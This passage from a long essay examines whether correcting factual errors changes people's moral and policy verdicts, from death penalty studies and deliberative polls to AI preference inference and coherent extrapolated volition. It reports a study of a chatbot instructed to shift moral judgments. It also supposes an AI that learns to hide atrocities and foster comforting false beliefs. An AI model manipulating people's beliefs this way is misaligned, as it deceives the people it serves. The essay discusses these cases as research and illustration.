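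Better information may not explain all of the added warmth. Democrats gained 0.71 in accuracy and 0.46 in warmth, while Republicans gained 0.22 and 0.29. If warmth came only from accuracy, at the Democrats' rate, Republicans should have gained about 0.14 in warmth. Perhaps some of the warmth came from having a pleasant conversation with a supposed opponent.

*Changes in attitudes toward meat consumption* (2025) also compares people's views before and after, here for 101 people who talked with ChatGPT. Afterwards they were less committed to eating meat and less convinced that it is necessary and natural, but they found it just as normal and just as nice. Whether people need meat to be healthy is largely a factual question, whereas a chatbot can offer few facts that would change how much someone likes the taste.

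Chatbots can also change moral judgments without correcting a false belief. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people discussed moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgments. It made some judgments stricter and others more lenient, and the shifts were larger two weeks later. Conversations with a control chatbot had no such effect. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues had 1,108 Americans talk with a chatbot that either encouraged them to take immigrants' perspective or discussed smartphones. The conversations about immigration reduced prejudice slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

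*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that chatbots arguing for cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants changed opinions more than videos of human advocates did. The chatbots typically wrote about 600 words, while the videos lasted at most a minute, so the comparison somewhat favours the chatbots. The experiment measured agreement with a policy, but it didn't first identify a false belief and then correct it, so a change in someone's verdict after talking to a chatbot also doesn't show that the verdict had rested on a factual error.

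True statements do not always bring people closer to the speaker's view. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), a chatbot used only factual information but framed it in terms of a particular value. Some participants whose position conflicted with that value became more committed to their position. They may have accepted the facts but disliked the conclusion the chatbot seemed to be leading them toward.

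### Belief change and verdict change

The table shows the change in belief alongside the change in verdict, or in the closest thing to a verdict that the researchers measured. "SD" stands for standard deviations. The studies use different scales, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

| Study and correction | Control group? | Change in belief | Change in verdict or nearest measure |
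|---|---|---|---|
| Holden and colleagues, parents: research on physical punishment | Yes | No separate figure | Approval fell, effect size 0.40 |
| Hopkins and colleagues: number of immigrants | Yes | Estimates fell | Little change |
| Grigorieff and colleagues, larger experiment: five facts about immigrants | Yes | 0.28 SD more favourable | General opinions 0.12 SD better; policy views 0.05 SD, not significant |
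| Grigorieff and colleagues, online workers after four weeks | Yes | 0.21 SD more favourable | General opinions 0.14 SD better; policy views 0.12 SD |
| Alesina and colleagues: number and origins of immigrants | Yes | Little change | No increase in support for redistribution |
| Rovelo and colleagues: food stamp use | Yes | Overestimates fell | No detectable change |
| Puryear and colleagues: opponent condemns six wrongs | Yes | Estimate 8.5%, against 15.4% | Dehumanisation 3.81, against 4.52 |
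| Puryear and colleagues: opponent condemns one wrong | Yes | No significant change | Dehumanisation 3.93, against 4.52 |
| Bursztyn and colleagues: other men's support for women's work | Yes | Men thought more neighbours were in favour | Own verdict not measured again; sign-ups rose 9 points |
| Deutchman and colleagues: a bad behaviour is common | No, before and after | Others' approval 0.81 SD higher | Own moral judgment 0.007 SD, not significant |
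| Rabb and colleagues: antisemitic conspiracy theories | Yes | Substantial fall | Antisemitism fell |
| *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*: the other party's attitudes | No, before and after | 0.46 SD more accurate | 0.37 SD warmer |

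## What an informed majority would think

The immigration experiments corrected five facts at most. A policy usually depends on more than five, and a voter who learns the truth about one can still be wrong about the others. *Informed opinion* is the view a public holds, or researchers estimate it would hold, once it has the relevant facts.

Researchers study informed opinion in three ways. They can teach people about an issue and compare their opinions before and after. They can bring a cross-section of the public together to question experts and discuss the issue. Or they can use survey data to estimate what people would think if they knew as much as the best-informed people of a similar background. All three methods concern real people with ordinary biases, whereas some philosophers ask what an idealised observer would think.

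### Marshall's prediction about the death penalty

The longest-running test began with Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion in *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), in which he and four other members of the US Supreme Court struck down the death penalty as states then applied it. About half of Americans told Gallup that year that they favoured it for murder. Marshall thought such polls were of little use because most people knew almost nothing about the penalty. He asked instead whether people would find it shocking and unjust if they were "fully informed" about its aims and drawbacks.

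He said they would need to know, among other things, that executions deter murder no better than life imprisonment and cost more, and that convicted murderers rarely kill again. For anyone still hesitating, he added that courts had sentenced innocent people to death and that the penalty fell unequally on different races. Of the 455 people executed for rape since 1930, 405 were black.

Later researchers drew three claims from the opinion, which they call the Marshall hypotheses:

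1. The public knows little about the death penalty.
2. An informed public would oppose it.
3. Information would not move people who support it because they want retribution.

The third claim is only loosely Marshall's. He wrote that the desire for retribution "might influence" people's moral view, but predicted that most citizens would condemn the death penalty anyway, because he couldn't believe that Americans would knowingly support "purposeless vengeance". He assumed too much, because someone who thinks a murderer deserves to die doesn't consider the execution purposeless, even if it deters nobody.

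One of Marshall's facts is also less certain than he thought. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed decades of studies and concluded that they don't show whether the death penalty raises murder rates, lowers them or has no effect. A fully informed citizen would know that the question is open. In many of the tests, people were instead taught that the penalty has no deterrent effect, or that there is little evidence of one.

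### Essays and courses

Austin Sarat and Neil Vidmar published the first test in 1976. They gave 181 randomly chosen residents of Amherst, Massachusetts, one of four essays, according to Clarke, Lambert and Whitt's *Executing the Innocent*. One criticised the case for deterrence, another described problems such as discrimination and botched executions, a third combined the two, and the last was unrelated to the death penalty. Support fell among those who read about the death penalty, but most still did not oppose it. Clarke and colleagues call the fall substantial, but Cox (2010), in *Assessing the Malleability of Student Death Penalty Attitudes*, reports that most of the changes were not statistically significant.

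When the Court allowed executions to resume in 1976, Justice Marshall wrote in his dissent in *Gregg v. Georgia* that a recent study had confirmed his view of informed opinion. But the participants had spent only about an hour on the task and had no chance to discuss what they read.

In a Canadian study, Vidmar and Tony Dittenhoffer gave students more time to learn about the death penalty. The students read a 3,500-word essay and further material in the library, then met in discussion groups. About half had supported the death penalty beforehand. Afterwards, 24% supported it and 71% opposed it. This is the most dramatic result in the literature, but the whole study had only 39 participants.

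Most later researchers used college courses, which come closer to making people "fully informed". For *Knowledge and death penalty opinion* (1991), Bohm, Clark and Aveni studied 272 students in Alabama, 190 of whom took a class on the death penalty for two hours a day over four weeks. The class covered deterrence, cost, discrimination, wrongful convictions and the arguments for retribution. Support fell modestly, but most of the class still favoured the penalty at the end. The second claim held in some of the researchers' tests but not all.

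Bohm later tested the claims again in *Knowledge And Death Penalty Opinion* (Lee, Bohm and Pazzani, 2014), which compared students in a death penalty class with students in another criminal justice class. The students knew little at the start, as Marshall's first claim predicts, but learning more did not make them less supportive. *The Impact of Specific Knowledge on Death Penalty Opposition* (Harmon, Falco and Taylor, 2022) is more favorable to Marshall. Among 122 students in death penalty classes, greater knowledge was associated with increased opposition.

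The amount of teaching may explain some of the variation. In *Does depth of information matter?*, Harmon, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared a semester-long course on the death penalty, a week of lectures on it within an introductory course, and a sociology course that didn't mention it. Among the 168 students, opposition to the death penalty rose most in the semester-long course. But students who choose to spend a semester on the subject may be more willing than others to change their minds about it.

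The first of Marshall's claims has held up well. The evidence for the second is weak, because information often reduces support for the death penalty a little but rarely turns majority support into majority opposition.

### Whether people who want retribution resist the facts

The early evidence favoured the third claim. In Amherst, people who scored high on a measure of retribution hardly changed their view, while those who scored low changed theirs more. Bohm and colleagues found the same pattern in Alabama. This makes sense if supporters who score low rely on deterrence or cost, which the class covered at length.

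Later studies did not find this pattern. *Can Information Change Public Opinion?* (Cochran and Chamlin, 2005) followed 70 students through a six-week course in Florida. Attitudes tended to move in the direction Marshall predicted, and students who wanted retribution were no more resistant than the others. The study had no control group, so something other than the course may have caused the change, but that wouldn't explain why both groups changed alike. In Cox's experiment with 362 students, the desire for retribution also did not help explain who changed.

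Lee and colleagues found that supporters did not change their opinions, whether they scored high or low on retribution. We therefore can't conclude that retribution kept the high scorers from changing. Lee and colleagues still count their results as strong support for the third claim, because the high scorers did not change.

Researchers understandably expected resistance. In 1983 Phoebe Ellsworth and Lee Ross published a survey of 500 Californians, most of whom said they would keep their view of the death penalty even if they were wrong about deterrence. But as with modified food, what people say would change their minds isn't a reliable guide to what does. Supporters may also cite retribution because it is harder to refute than deterrence.

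### Students, instructors and fading effects

Nearly all the participants in these studies were students, many of them in criminal justice. They were younger than the general public and more used to changing their minds in a classroom. Most had picked the course themselves. Researchers can't easily assign students to courses at random, so a class on the death penalty may differ from its control group before the first lecture.

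The teacher may also have influenced the results. Cox notes that in several of Bohm's studies the instructor told the class at the outset that he opposed the death penalty. Although he presented both sides and argued against whatever view students expressed, some may still have written what they thought he wanted to read. In one of these courses, however, Bohm had students state their position publicly at the start of every class, and their opinions did not change, perhaps because they found it awkward to contradict what they had already told their classmates.

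Bohm and his colleagues wrote to former students two and three years after the courses and found that their opinions had returned nearly to where they began. About ten years after the course, support for the death penalty was at least as high. The students may have forgotten the facts or stopped believing them, in which case they were no longer informed and their opinions are weak evidence about Marshall's claim. But some may have remembered the facts and decided, once away from the class, that these mattered less than they had thought. Their later opinions would then be better evidence of what informed people think than their opinions at the end of the course.

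### What information about wrongful convictions does

Someone who supports the death penalty because murderers deserve it still relies on the factual belief that the people the state executes are murderers. Clarke and colleagues therefore expected evidence of wrongful convictions to affect supporters who are unmoved by evidence on deterrence. In autumn 1999 they randomly assigned criminal justice students at a Midwestern university to read one of three essays. The essay on wrongful death sentences reported that, for every five to seven executions, one prisoner had left death row because they were proven innocent.

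Among the 107 students who read this essay, support fell from 55% to 46%, and opposition rose from 28% to 37%. In the control group, which read about theories of punishment, support stayed at 65%. Ten minutes of reading brought support below half, though most of the students who changed their view moved only one step on a seven-point scale.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that innocence affects opinion more than deterrence does, but their evidence is weak. On their scale, where 7 means the strongest opposition, the average rose by 0.54 with the innocence essay (from 3.53 to 4.07), by 0.38 with the deterrence essay (from 3.16 to 3.54), and by 0.06 in the control group. The researchers compared the groups' final averages, which made the deterrence essay look less effective than it was because its readers had started out more supportive. They also didn't report separate results for students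 who wanted retribution, so the study doesn't directly test the idea behind it.

Later studies found less change in opinion. Cox gave students a short passage about one of five problems with the death penalty, or about all five. Views changed significantly among students who read about cost or discrimination against the poor, but not among those who read about wrongful convictions. In a 2022 study by Harmon and colleagues, learning about cost, deterrence and the race of victims predicted a change of opinion, while learning about innocence did not.

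Perhaps most Americans already knew about wrongful convictions. By June 2000, 80% believed that the country had executed an innocent person within the previous five years. That belief also doesn't always weaken support for the death penalty. In a 1998 survey of 707 students that Clarke and colleagues describe, 63% of those who supported the death penalty thought innocent people had been executed, and 61% said it was unacceptable to execute any innocent person. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of the supporters must have held both beliefs, which together seem to count against the penalty. They may have thought such errors no longer happened, or never considered the two beliefs together.

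People who know that wrongful convictions happen can still be wrong about how often. *The Effect of Wrongful Conviction Rate on Death Penalty Support* finds, in three years of Gallup data, that people who think wrongful convictions are more frequent support the death penalty less. In those data, different beliefs about the error rate account for the lower support among black Americans. This is a correlation, so some people may have raised their estimates because they already opposed the penalty.

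Robert Norris and Kevin Mullinix tested the effects of statistics and individual stories in the experiments of *Framing innocence*. The University of Kansas' *Public opinion on wrongful convictions swayed by entertainment series, study finds* (2019) reports that accounts of individual cases changed opinion more than statistics did. An individual case also contributed to Michigan's abolition of the death penalty in 1846. Ontario had hanged Patrick Fitzpatrick for a rape to which someone else later confessed.

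A person moved by a story about an innocent man's execution may not be better informed. Anyone who already knows that courts make mistakes learns almost nothing from one more case about how often they make them. But a percentage doesn't give anyone the vivid awareness of an innocent man on the scaffold that Brandt would have thought necessary. A story about a murder victim would be just as vivid, and would presumably increase support for the death penalty.

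### Estimating informed opinion from surveys

Teaching a few dozen students provides little evidence about a whole country. The political scientist Scott Althaus (1998, 2003) instead used large national surveys that measured both people's opinions and their knowledge of political facts, such as which party controlled the House of Representatives.

The best-informed people tend to be older, richer and better educated, which also affects their opinions. Althaus therefore modelled how opinion varies with knowledge within each social group, rather than just counting the opinions of the best-informed. He then predicted what each person would think if they had the highest level of knowledge but were otherwise the same, and averaged the predictions.

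Suppose a town has 100 people, half of them old and half young. This is how many of them support a ban:

| Group | People | Support the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Old, poorly informed | 40 | 32 (80%) |
| Old, well informed | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Young, poorly informed | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Young, well informed | 40 | 12 (30%) |

The ban has 56 supporters, a majority. Among the 50 well-informed people, only 18 support it, or 36%, but most of those people are young. The model keeps the town's mix of ages. It can be written as

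support = 0.60 − 0.30 × *k* + 0.20 × *a* + 0.10 × *k* × *a*

where *k* is 1 for someone well informed and 0 otherwise, and *a* is 1 for someone old and 0 otherwise. The last term allows knowledge to have a different effect on the old, whose support it lowers by 20 points, than on the young, whose support it lowers by 30. If we set *k* to 1 for everybody, predicted support is 60% among the old and 30% among the young, or 45% overall. On this estimate, an informed town would reject the ban. Althaus did the same with many more characteristics, and his estimates of informed opinion differed from the actual polls by about seven percentage points on average.

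The method assumes that poorly informed people who learned the facts would come to think like the well-informed people in their group. But the two may also differ in ways the survey didn't measure. Perhaps curious people both follow the news and dislike bans. If curiosity explained the whole gap within each group, 56 people out of 100 would still support the ban after everyone learned the facts. If it explained half, support would fall to 70% among the poorly informed old people and 45% among the poorly informed young ones, leaving 50.5 supporters out of 100, still a bare majority. Whether an informed majority would support the ban therefore depends on how much of the gap is due to knowledge itself, which the survey can't measure.

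An estimate of informed opinion based on general political knowledge can also miss people's errors about specific facts. A person can know which party controls the House and have no idea whether crime is rising. In experiments by Martin Gilens (2001), a random part of a national sample learned, for example, that crime had fallen or how little of the federal budget goes to foreign aid. These facts changed people's policy preferences, an effect that measures of general knowledge had not captured. The facts had the most influence on people who already knew a lot about politics, whom such an estimate treats as fully informed.

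### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think under good conditions. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, invite the respondents to an event lasting a day or more, and send them balanced briefing material. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, agree on questions to put to competing experts, and then answer the survey again.

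In September 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend near Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy at an event called America in One Room. A control group of more than 800 people answered the same questions without attending. Fishkin and his colleagues (2021) report large changes among the participants compared with the control group, often on the proposals that had divided the parties most. The share of Republican participants who wanted undocumented immigrants to have to go home before applying to live in the United States permanently fell from 79% to 40%. Democrats moved away from some expensive proposals, and their support for giving children a government savings bond fell from 62% to 21%.

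These changes are far larger than those in the immigration experiments. Participants received much more information over the weekend, including arguments about how a policy would work. But Republicans also met voters who disagreed with them and probably found many of them likeable, much as participants in another experiment thought better of the other party after learning about TeresaJ. The people who came had also agreed to spend a weekend talking about politics with strangers, which many voters would refuse to do.

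Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer tried to separate learning from discussion in a study of an Australian citizens' jury, in which a dozen or so people considered what to do about a road through a rainforest. They measured opinions at several points and found that most of the change came while the jurors were visiting the site and hearing the evidence, before their formal discussion. If that is typical, deliberative polls mostly show the effect of learning and thinking. But one small jury can't establish that, and the jurors must have talked informally before the formal discussion began.

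### Whether informed opinion has one answer

Every method so far requires someone to choose the facts. Marshall chose facts that count against the death penalty, and most researchers followed him. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its Antithesis*, questioned whether there is one objective set of facts to teach. They gave each of 187 undergraduates information that either supported or opposed the death penalty. Students who initially opposed it became significantly less opposed, while initial supporters did not change significantly. Taken alone, this study might suggest that an informed public would support the death penalty more.

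Giving people all the relevant information doesn't always produce the largest effect, or even a clear one. In Cox's experiment, students who read about all five problems did not change their views significantly, but those who read only about cost did. The difference may be due to chance, since Cox also found that the type of information had no significant effect on how much people's views changed. A long list may also weaken the effect of its strongest item.

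Showing people evidence on both sides may push them further apart. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty one study suggesting that it deters murder and another suggesting that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was better conducted, and each reported becoming more extreme. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran larger experiments, including one on capital punishment, and found no such backlash. People tended to move in the direction of the evidence they saw, whichever side they started on. That is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform the public, but it also means that what an informed majority would think depends partly on which evidence it is shown.

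The order in which material is presented can also affect people's answers, as it did in the survey on redistribution by Alesina and colleagues. Suppose two halves of a town read the same ten facts about a ban. Support is 54% in the half that reads the facts about victims first, and 47% in the half that reads the facts about cost first. Both halves are equally informed, so there is no reason to call either figure the town's real view.

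The deeper difficulty is that people need values to decide which facts are relevant. In *Capital Punishment in the Era of Globalization*, Lachappelle (2014) found that 216 Californian students became less supportive of the death penalty after learning about its international context. That context is relevant to someone who thinks the practice of other democracies is a sign of what is decent, but a distraction, and perhaps a form of pressure, to someone who thinks Americans should decide for themselves. One remedy is to let people ask for the facts that matter to them, as deliberative polls partly do, although they can't ask about a problem they have never heard of.

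The question of what an informed majority would think sometimes has one answer and sometimes a range of answers. Surgeons who withheld anaesthetic from newborns mainly needed to know whether the drug was safe for the babies. Once a trial had settled that, it is hard to think of other true facts that would have changed their minds back. Many facts are relevant to the death penalty, some favouring it and others counting against it, and an important one, whether it deters crime, remains unknown. So there is probably no exact percentage of Americans who would support it if informed.

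The question of what the *majority* would think can still have an answer if every reasonable selection and order of the facts leaves most people on the same side. Whether it does depends partly on the size of the original majority. In 1994, 80% of Americans supported the death penalty. If information had reduced support by nine points, as the essay on wrongful convictions did among the Midwestern students, 71% would still have been in favour. By 2024 support was down to 53%, and the same drop would have left supporters in a minority.

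## Separating what people value from what they believe

Teaching a whole country the facts about a proposed ban would take years, and people forget much of what they learn. An AI system might instead work out what people value and recommend the policy those values would support if their false beliefs were corrected. If people want to prevent harm and wrongly think a practice is dangerous, the system would recommend the policy they would choose if they knew the practice was safe.

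Separating what people value from what they believe would let an AI disagree with a majority without imposing values of its own. But the AI would have to know which part of a verdict is the value and which is the belief.

### Fred and the diamond

The best-known version of the proposal comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), an essay on what a superintelligent AI should try to do, he imagines a man called Fred choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", meaning what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

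Yudkowsky proposed that the AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what we would want "if we knew more", thought more quickly, were the people we hope to be, and had matured together for longer. The AI would act where the resulting wishes agree strongly enough. Fred's boxes illustrate "if we knew more". We correct his belief about the boxes, leave his desire for the diamond unchanged, and see what he picks.

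The example is easy because we know what Fred wants, only one fact matters, and he will see his mistake as soon as he opens the box. Yudkowsky calls the difficulty of explaining someone's volition to their present self "distance". The distance is short if they would readily agree, and longer if they would first need years of education and argument. He imagines another Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, but would still be indignant to find box A empty. He calls this Fred's volition "muddled" and gives muddled wishes less weight. A weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

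Correcting facts doesn't remove every bad reason. In another example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. Fred actually hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalisation, so proving that Steve is harmless probably wouldn't help. Yudkowsky relies here on Fred's wish to become someone who doesn't hate, since that later Fred would be horrified by the plan. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, gives a milder example in which someone wants to outlaw green shoes and believes their motive is kindness. They would change their mind if they saw a printout of their own emotions that included a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes.

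These examples involve much more than replacing a false belief about risk. If a majority supports a harsh policy out of contempt for the people it affects, an AI that corrects only the majority's beliefs about those people and keeps the majority's values will keep the contempt too.

Yudkowsky also warns people against doing this to each other. He thinks we should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because we are too bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering in their lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligent AI would need different precautions, partly because it could know far more about Fred's mind. But an AI that has only survey answers is in much the same position as Fred's friend.

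Even a friend has to guess at what someone values. In one of Arbital's examples, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator and bring that instead. The lemonade is helpful if your friend wanted a cold drink and useless if the juice was for a cake, and you can't tell which from the request alone.

### Two supporters of the same ban

The same problem arises with verdicts. Suppose Ruth and Omar both support banning a practice, even though they put the badness of the ban's drawbacks at 10. Ruth believes the practice has a 0.30 probability of causing a harm whose badness she puts at 100. Omar believes the probability is 0.03 and puts the badness at 1,000. Each expects harm of 30, which outweighs the drawbacks.

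The true probability is 0.03. If Ruth learns this, the harm she expects falls to 3 and she opposes the ban. Omar already knew it and still supports the ban. So an AI that keeps people's values and corrects their beliefs should oppose the ban on Ruth's behalf and support it on Omar's, even though both gave the same verdict.

A pollster can't separate Ruth's and Omar's values from their beliefs by asking for more verdicts of the same kind, such as whether they would still want the ban at a cost of 20, 25 or 35. Both would accept any cost below 30 and reject any cost above it, so the pollster would learn only the product of the harm's probability and its badness. The pollster needs to ask about a case where they agree on the probability. If both agree that some other practice has a 1% chance of causing the same harm, Ruth will accept a cost of up to 1 to prevent it, and Omar will accept up to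 10.

Mistaking one of them for the other can be costly. By Ruth's values, the ban prevents harm worth 3 at a cost of 10, a loss of 7. By Omar's, it prevents harm worth 30 at the same cost, a gain of 20. If *m* is the probability that a given supporter is like Ruth, the expected value of the ban to that supporter is

20 × (1 − *m*) − 7 × *m* = 20 − 27*m*

which is positive until *m* reaches about 0.74. An AI acting for this person should therefore be about three-quarters sure that the support comes from a false belief before it opposes the ban. (This assumes that a cost of 10 means the same to both of them, and other numbers would give a different threshold.) If an AI notices that a public is misinformed and immediately concludes that the public's verdict is wrong, it has skipped this step.

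### Inferring preferences from someone who may be mistaken

Computer scientists have long tried to infer what people want from what they do. The usual method assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from some random error. It does badly when the errors are systematic. For example, someone who smokes every day but wishes they could stop would appear to value smoking.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allowed for false beliefs and for temptation. Their program considers many possible people, each with a particular set of beliefs, preferences and weaknesses, and calculates how likely each would be to do what the observed person did. A possible person chooses an option with a probability proportional to

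*e*^(*α* × expected value)

where *α* measures how reliably they pick what seems best to them. If *α* is 0, they choose at random. If *α* is 1, they are about 2.7 times as likely to choose an option as one worth a single unit less. They calculate the expected value from their own beliefs, so someone can head confidently for a closed restaurant. The program then applies Bayes' rule:

P(person | actions) ∝ P(actions | person) × P(person)

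A description of the person is more credible the better it predicts what they did and the more plausible it was beforehand.

Evans and colleagues tested the program on small maps of a neighbourhood with two branches of a Donut Store, a Vegetarian Cafe and a Noodle Shop. On one map, someone takes a long route to the Vegetarian Cafe instead of a shorter one that passes a Donut Store. They may have wanted to avoid the temptation of doughnuts. But the long route also passes the Noodle Shop, which is closed, so they may have set out for noodles, not knowing it was closed, and settled for the cafe.

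The program gives a probability to each combination of belief and preference instead of picking one. If the walker was sure that the Noodle Shop was open, the best explanation of the route is that they like noodles a lot. If they knew it was closed, the route is no evidence of whether they like noodles. We therefore can't infer the walker's preference from the route without considering what they believed, just as we can't infer from Ruth's verdict how bad she thinks the harm is without knowing her estimate of the risk.

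The researchers then had 40 people explain the long route in their own words, and 31 explain another walk that ended at a Donut Store. Most of their explanations matched something the program could represent, such as a false belief that the Noodle Shop was open. For both walks, the three most likely kinds of explanation were the same for people and the program, with false beliefs and simple preferences ranked above temptation.

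In a further test, 50 people saw someone choose the Donut Store twice and the Vegetarian Cafe once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person really preferred the cafe and had twice given in to temptation, and 54% of the human judges thought so too. The two figures are close, but the judges were nearly evenly split, 27 to 23.

These results show that the program interprets behaviour much as people do, but they can't show that either is right, because the walkers were invented and had no real preferences to check against. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human guesses. The program also had to consider only a few possible mistakes, such as not knowing that a shop was closed, whereas a voter can be wrong about a policy in far more ways.

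### Why simple explanations are not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an AI couldn't work out people's values without first assuming a good deal about how they make mistakes, even by favoring simple explanations and however many observations it had.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into a *reward function*, which describes what the person values, and a *planner*, which turns those values into actions. The planner includes all of the person's reasoning, good or bad. An observer sees only the actions, and many combinations of reward function and planner produce the same actions. More data wouldn't show which combination is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation.

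Suppose a woman wants to protect children and is fairly good at it. We could also describe her as wanting children to come to harm but planning so perversely that she always does what a normal planner would do to protect them. This second description fits her behavior equally well and is almost as simple, because a programmer could turn the first description into the second by adding two minus signs, one to the values and one to the planner. We therefore can't distinguish her values from their exact opposite by preferring the simpler description.

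Some even simpler descriptions also fit Ruth's behavior. One is that she values nothing and acts by fixed habit. Another is that she values doing exactly what she does, whatever that is, and never makes a mistake. An AI that adopted this second description would find nothing to correct in anyone. It would conclude that Ruth values the ban for its own sake and would impose it on her behalf, even though she supports it because of a false belief.

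Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic description of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of decision. They note, for example, that irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this conjecture with informal arguments, but they prove the result about opposite values for any reasonable programming language.

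In practice, nobody thinks that a woman who protects children secretly wants to hurt them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as reasonable behaviour, which don't come from observation alone. An AI could borrow these assumptions. They easily rule out a secret wish to hurt the children, but they help less with ordinary disputes about whether a voter is misinformed, unusually worried or just disgusted. People also don't all share the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

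Their poker example is closer to the case of Ruth and Omar. Alice has a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare cards. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges from the cards that she probably will. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and judges from his confidence that he has the winning pair. The two aims are exact opposites, but combined with different beliefs about Bob's hand, they lead to the same call.

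We could learn more about what Alice wants by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, just as we could learn more about Ruth by asking about a risk she isn't mistaken about. But this works only if we assume that Alice tries to get what she wants given what she knows. That assumption is good for most people most of the time, but we couldn't have established it by watching Alice play poker.

### What statements and corrections add

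People can also tell us what they believe. If Ruth says 0.30 and Omar says 0.03, and both are sincere, their support for the ban implies that Ruth puts the harm's badness above 10/0.30, or about 33, and Omar puts it above 10/0.03, or about 333. Ruth might therefore care less about the harm than Omar does. A language model has a lot of this evidence, because people who write about a policy usually say why they support it.

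Some of those reasons are rationalisations, though, and people's estimates of risk can depend on their verdicts, as they did in the studies of children left alone. If Ruth's 0.30 comes partly from her disapproval, an AI that treats it as the cause will wrongly predict that she would drop her support on learning the true figure. In the studies of immigration and of political opponents, paying people for accurate guesses hardly changed their answers, which suggests that they mostly believed what they said but doesn't show why they believed it.

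Seeing how people respond to a correction is more useful. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, illustrate why with someone who repeatedly chooses between two actions and gets an apple or a banana each time. If the choice doesn't affect which fruit they get, a person who knows this will choose at random and reveal nothing about their tastes. A person who is still learning will tend to repeat an action that produced the fruit they like and abandon one that didn't, and this change in behaviour reveals their preference.

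Giles and Chan's simulated people learned from experience rather than from being told a statistic, but the same reasoning applies to a voter who has supported a ban for years. Her steady support doesn't show whether she is like Ruth or like Omar, but if she changes her mind on learning that the risk is 0.03, she was probably like Ruth. In one of their simulations, with 25 possible sets of preferences, a program that treated a learner as someone with settled habits assigned the true set a probability barely above the 4% expected by chance. An AI that ignores that people are still learning may therefore misread them badly.

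Corrections can also mislead, because people don't always believe them. Suppose 80 of 100 supporters are like Ruth and 20 are like Omar. All of them see the correct figure, but 30% of those like Ruth don't believe it. These 24 people still support the ban, as do the 20 like Omar. Before the correction, an AI could be 80% sure that any given supporter was like Ruth, which is above the 74% threshold for opposing the ban on that person's behalf. Afterwards, only 24 of the 44 remaining supporters are like Ruth, or about 55%, which is below the threshold. If the AI then asks these 44 people what they think the risk is, it can tell the two groups apart, because the 24 will presumably say 0.30 and the 20 will say 0.03.

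Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies to all of this, because statements and reactions to evidence are also behaviour. An AI has to assume that people usually say what they believe, and that someone who changes their mind after learning a fact did so because the fact mattered to them. These assumptions, which we also make about our friends, seem safe enough for an AI to start from, provided it looks for cases where they fail.

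### Wanting ghosts to be happy

The mistaken beliefs discussed so far have been about how likely something is or which shop is open, but people can also be wrong about what exists. The AI researcher John Wentworth discusses this in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), where he argues that people's values are about things in their own picture of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. We infer these things from what reaches our eyes and ears rather than observing them directly, so Wentworth calls them "latent variables", a term from statistics for quantities inferred from other data.

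People want the world to be a certain way, and not just to believe that it is. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of several possible worlds and asks which they prefer. Genocide is taking place in some of these worlds but is visible in only a few of the pictures. The person ranks the worlds where they notice mass graves low, and the AI concludes that they want genocides kept out of the news. It has learned to give the person pleasing beliefs about the world, when it should have learned what they want the world to be like. Such an AI would have no reason to correct a comforting false belief, and might even try to produce one.

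An AI has to find out what in the real world a person's values refer to, and sometimes those values refer to nothing that exists. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to think that they are. If there are no ghosts, it isn't clear what an AI should do for this person.

In a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), Abram Demski considers the reply that this isn't a problem. If there are no ghosts, there are no unhappy ghosts, and the AI can work on something else. That seems right for someone who lights incense for ghosts once a year but mostly cares about things that have nothing to do with ghosts.

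Demski therefore makes the example harder. Suppose you and nearly everyone you know try to please the ghosts of your ancestors, and you cite the ghosts to explain why people should be honest, work hard and not murder their relatives. You then learn that there are no ghosts. You might keep all of these values and drop the explanation. You might drop everything you had justified by the ghosts, and be left with pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or you might try to work out which values you would have had anyway and which ones the belief in ghosts had distorted.

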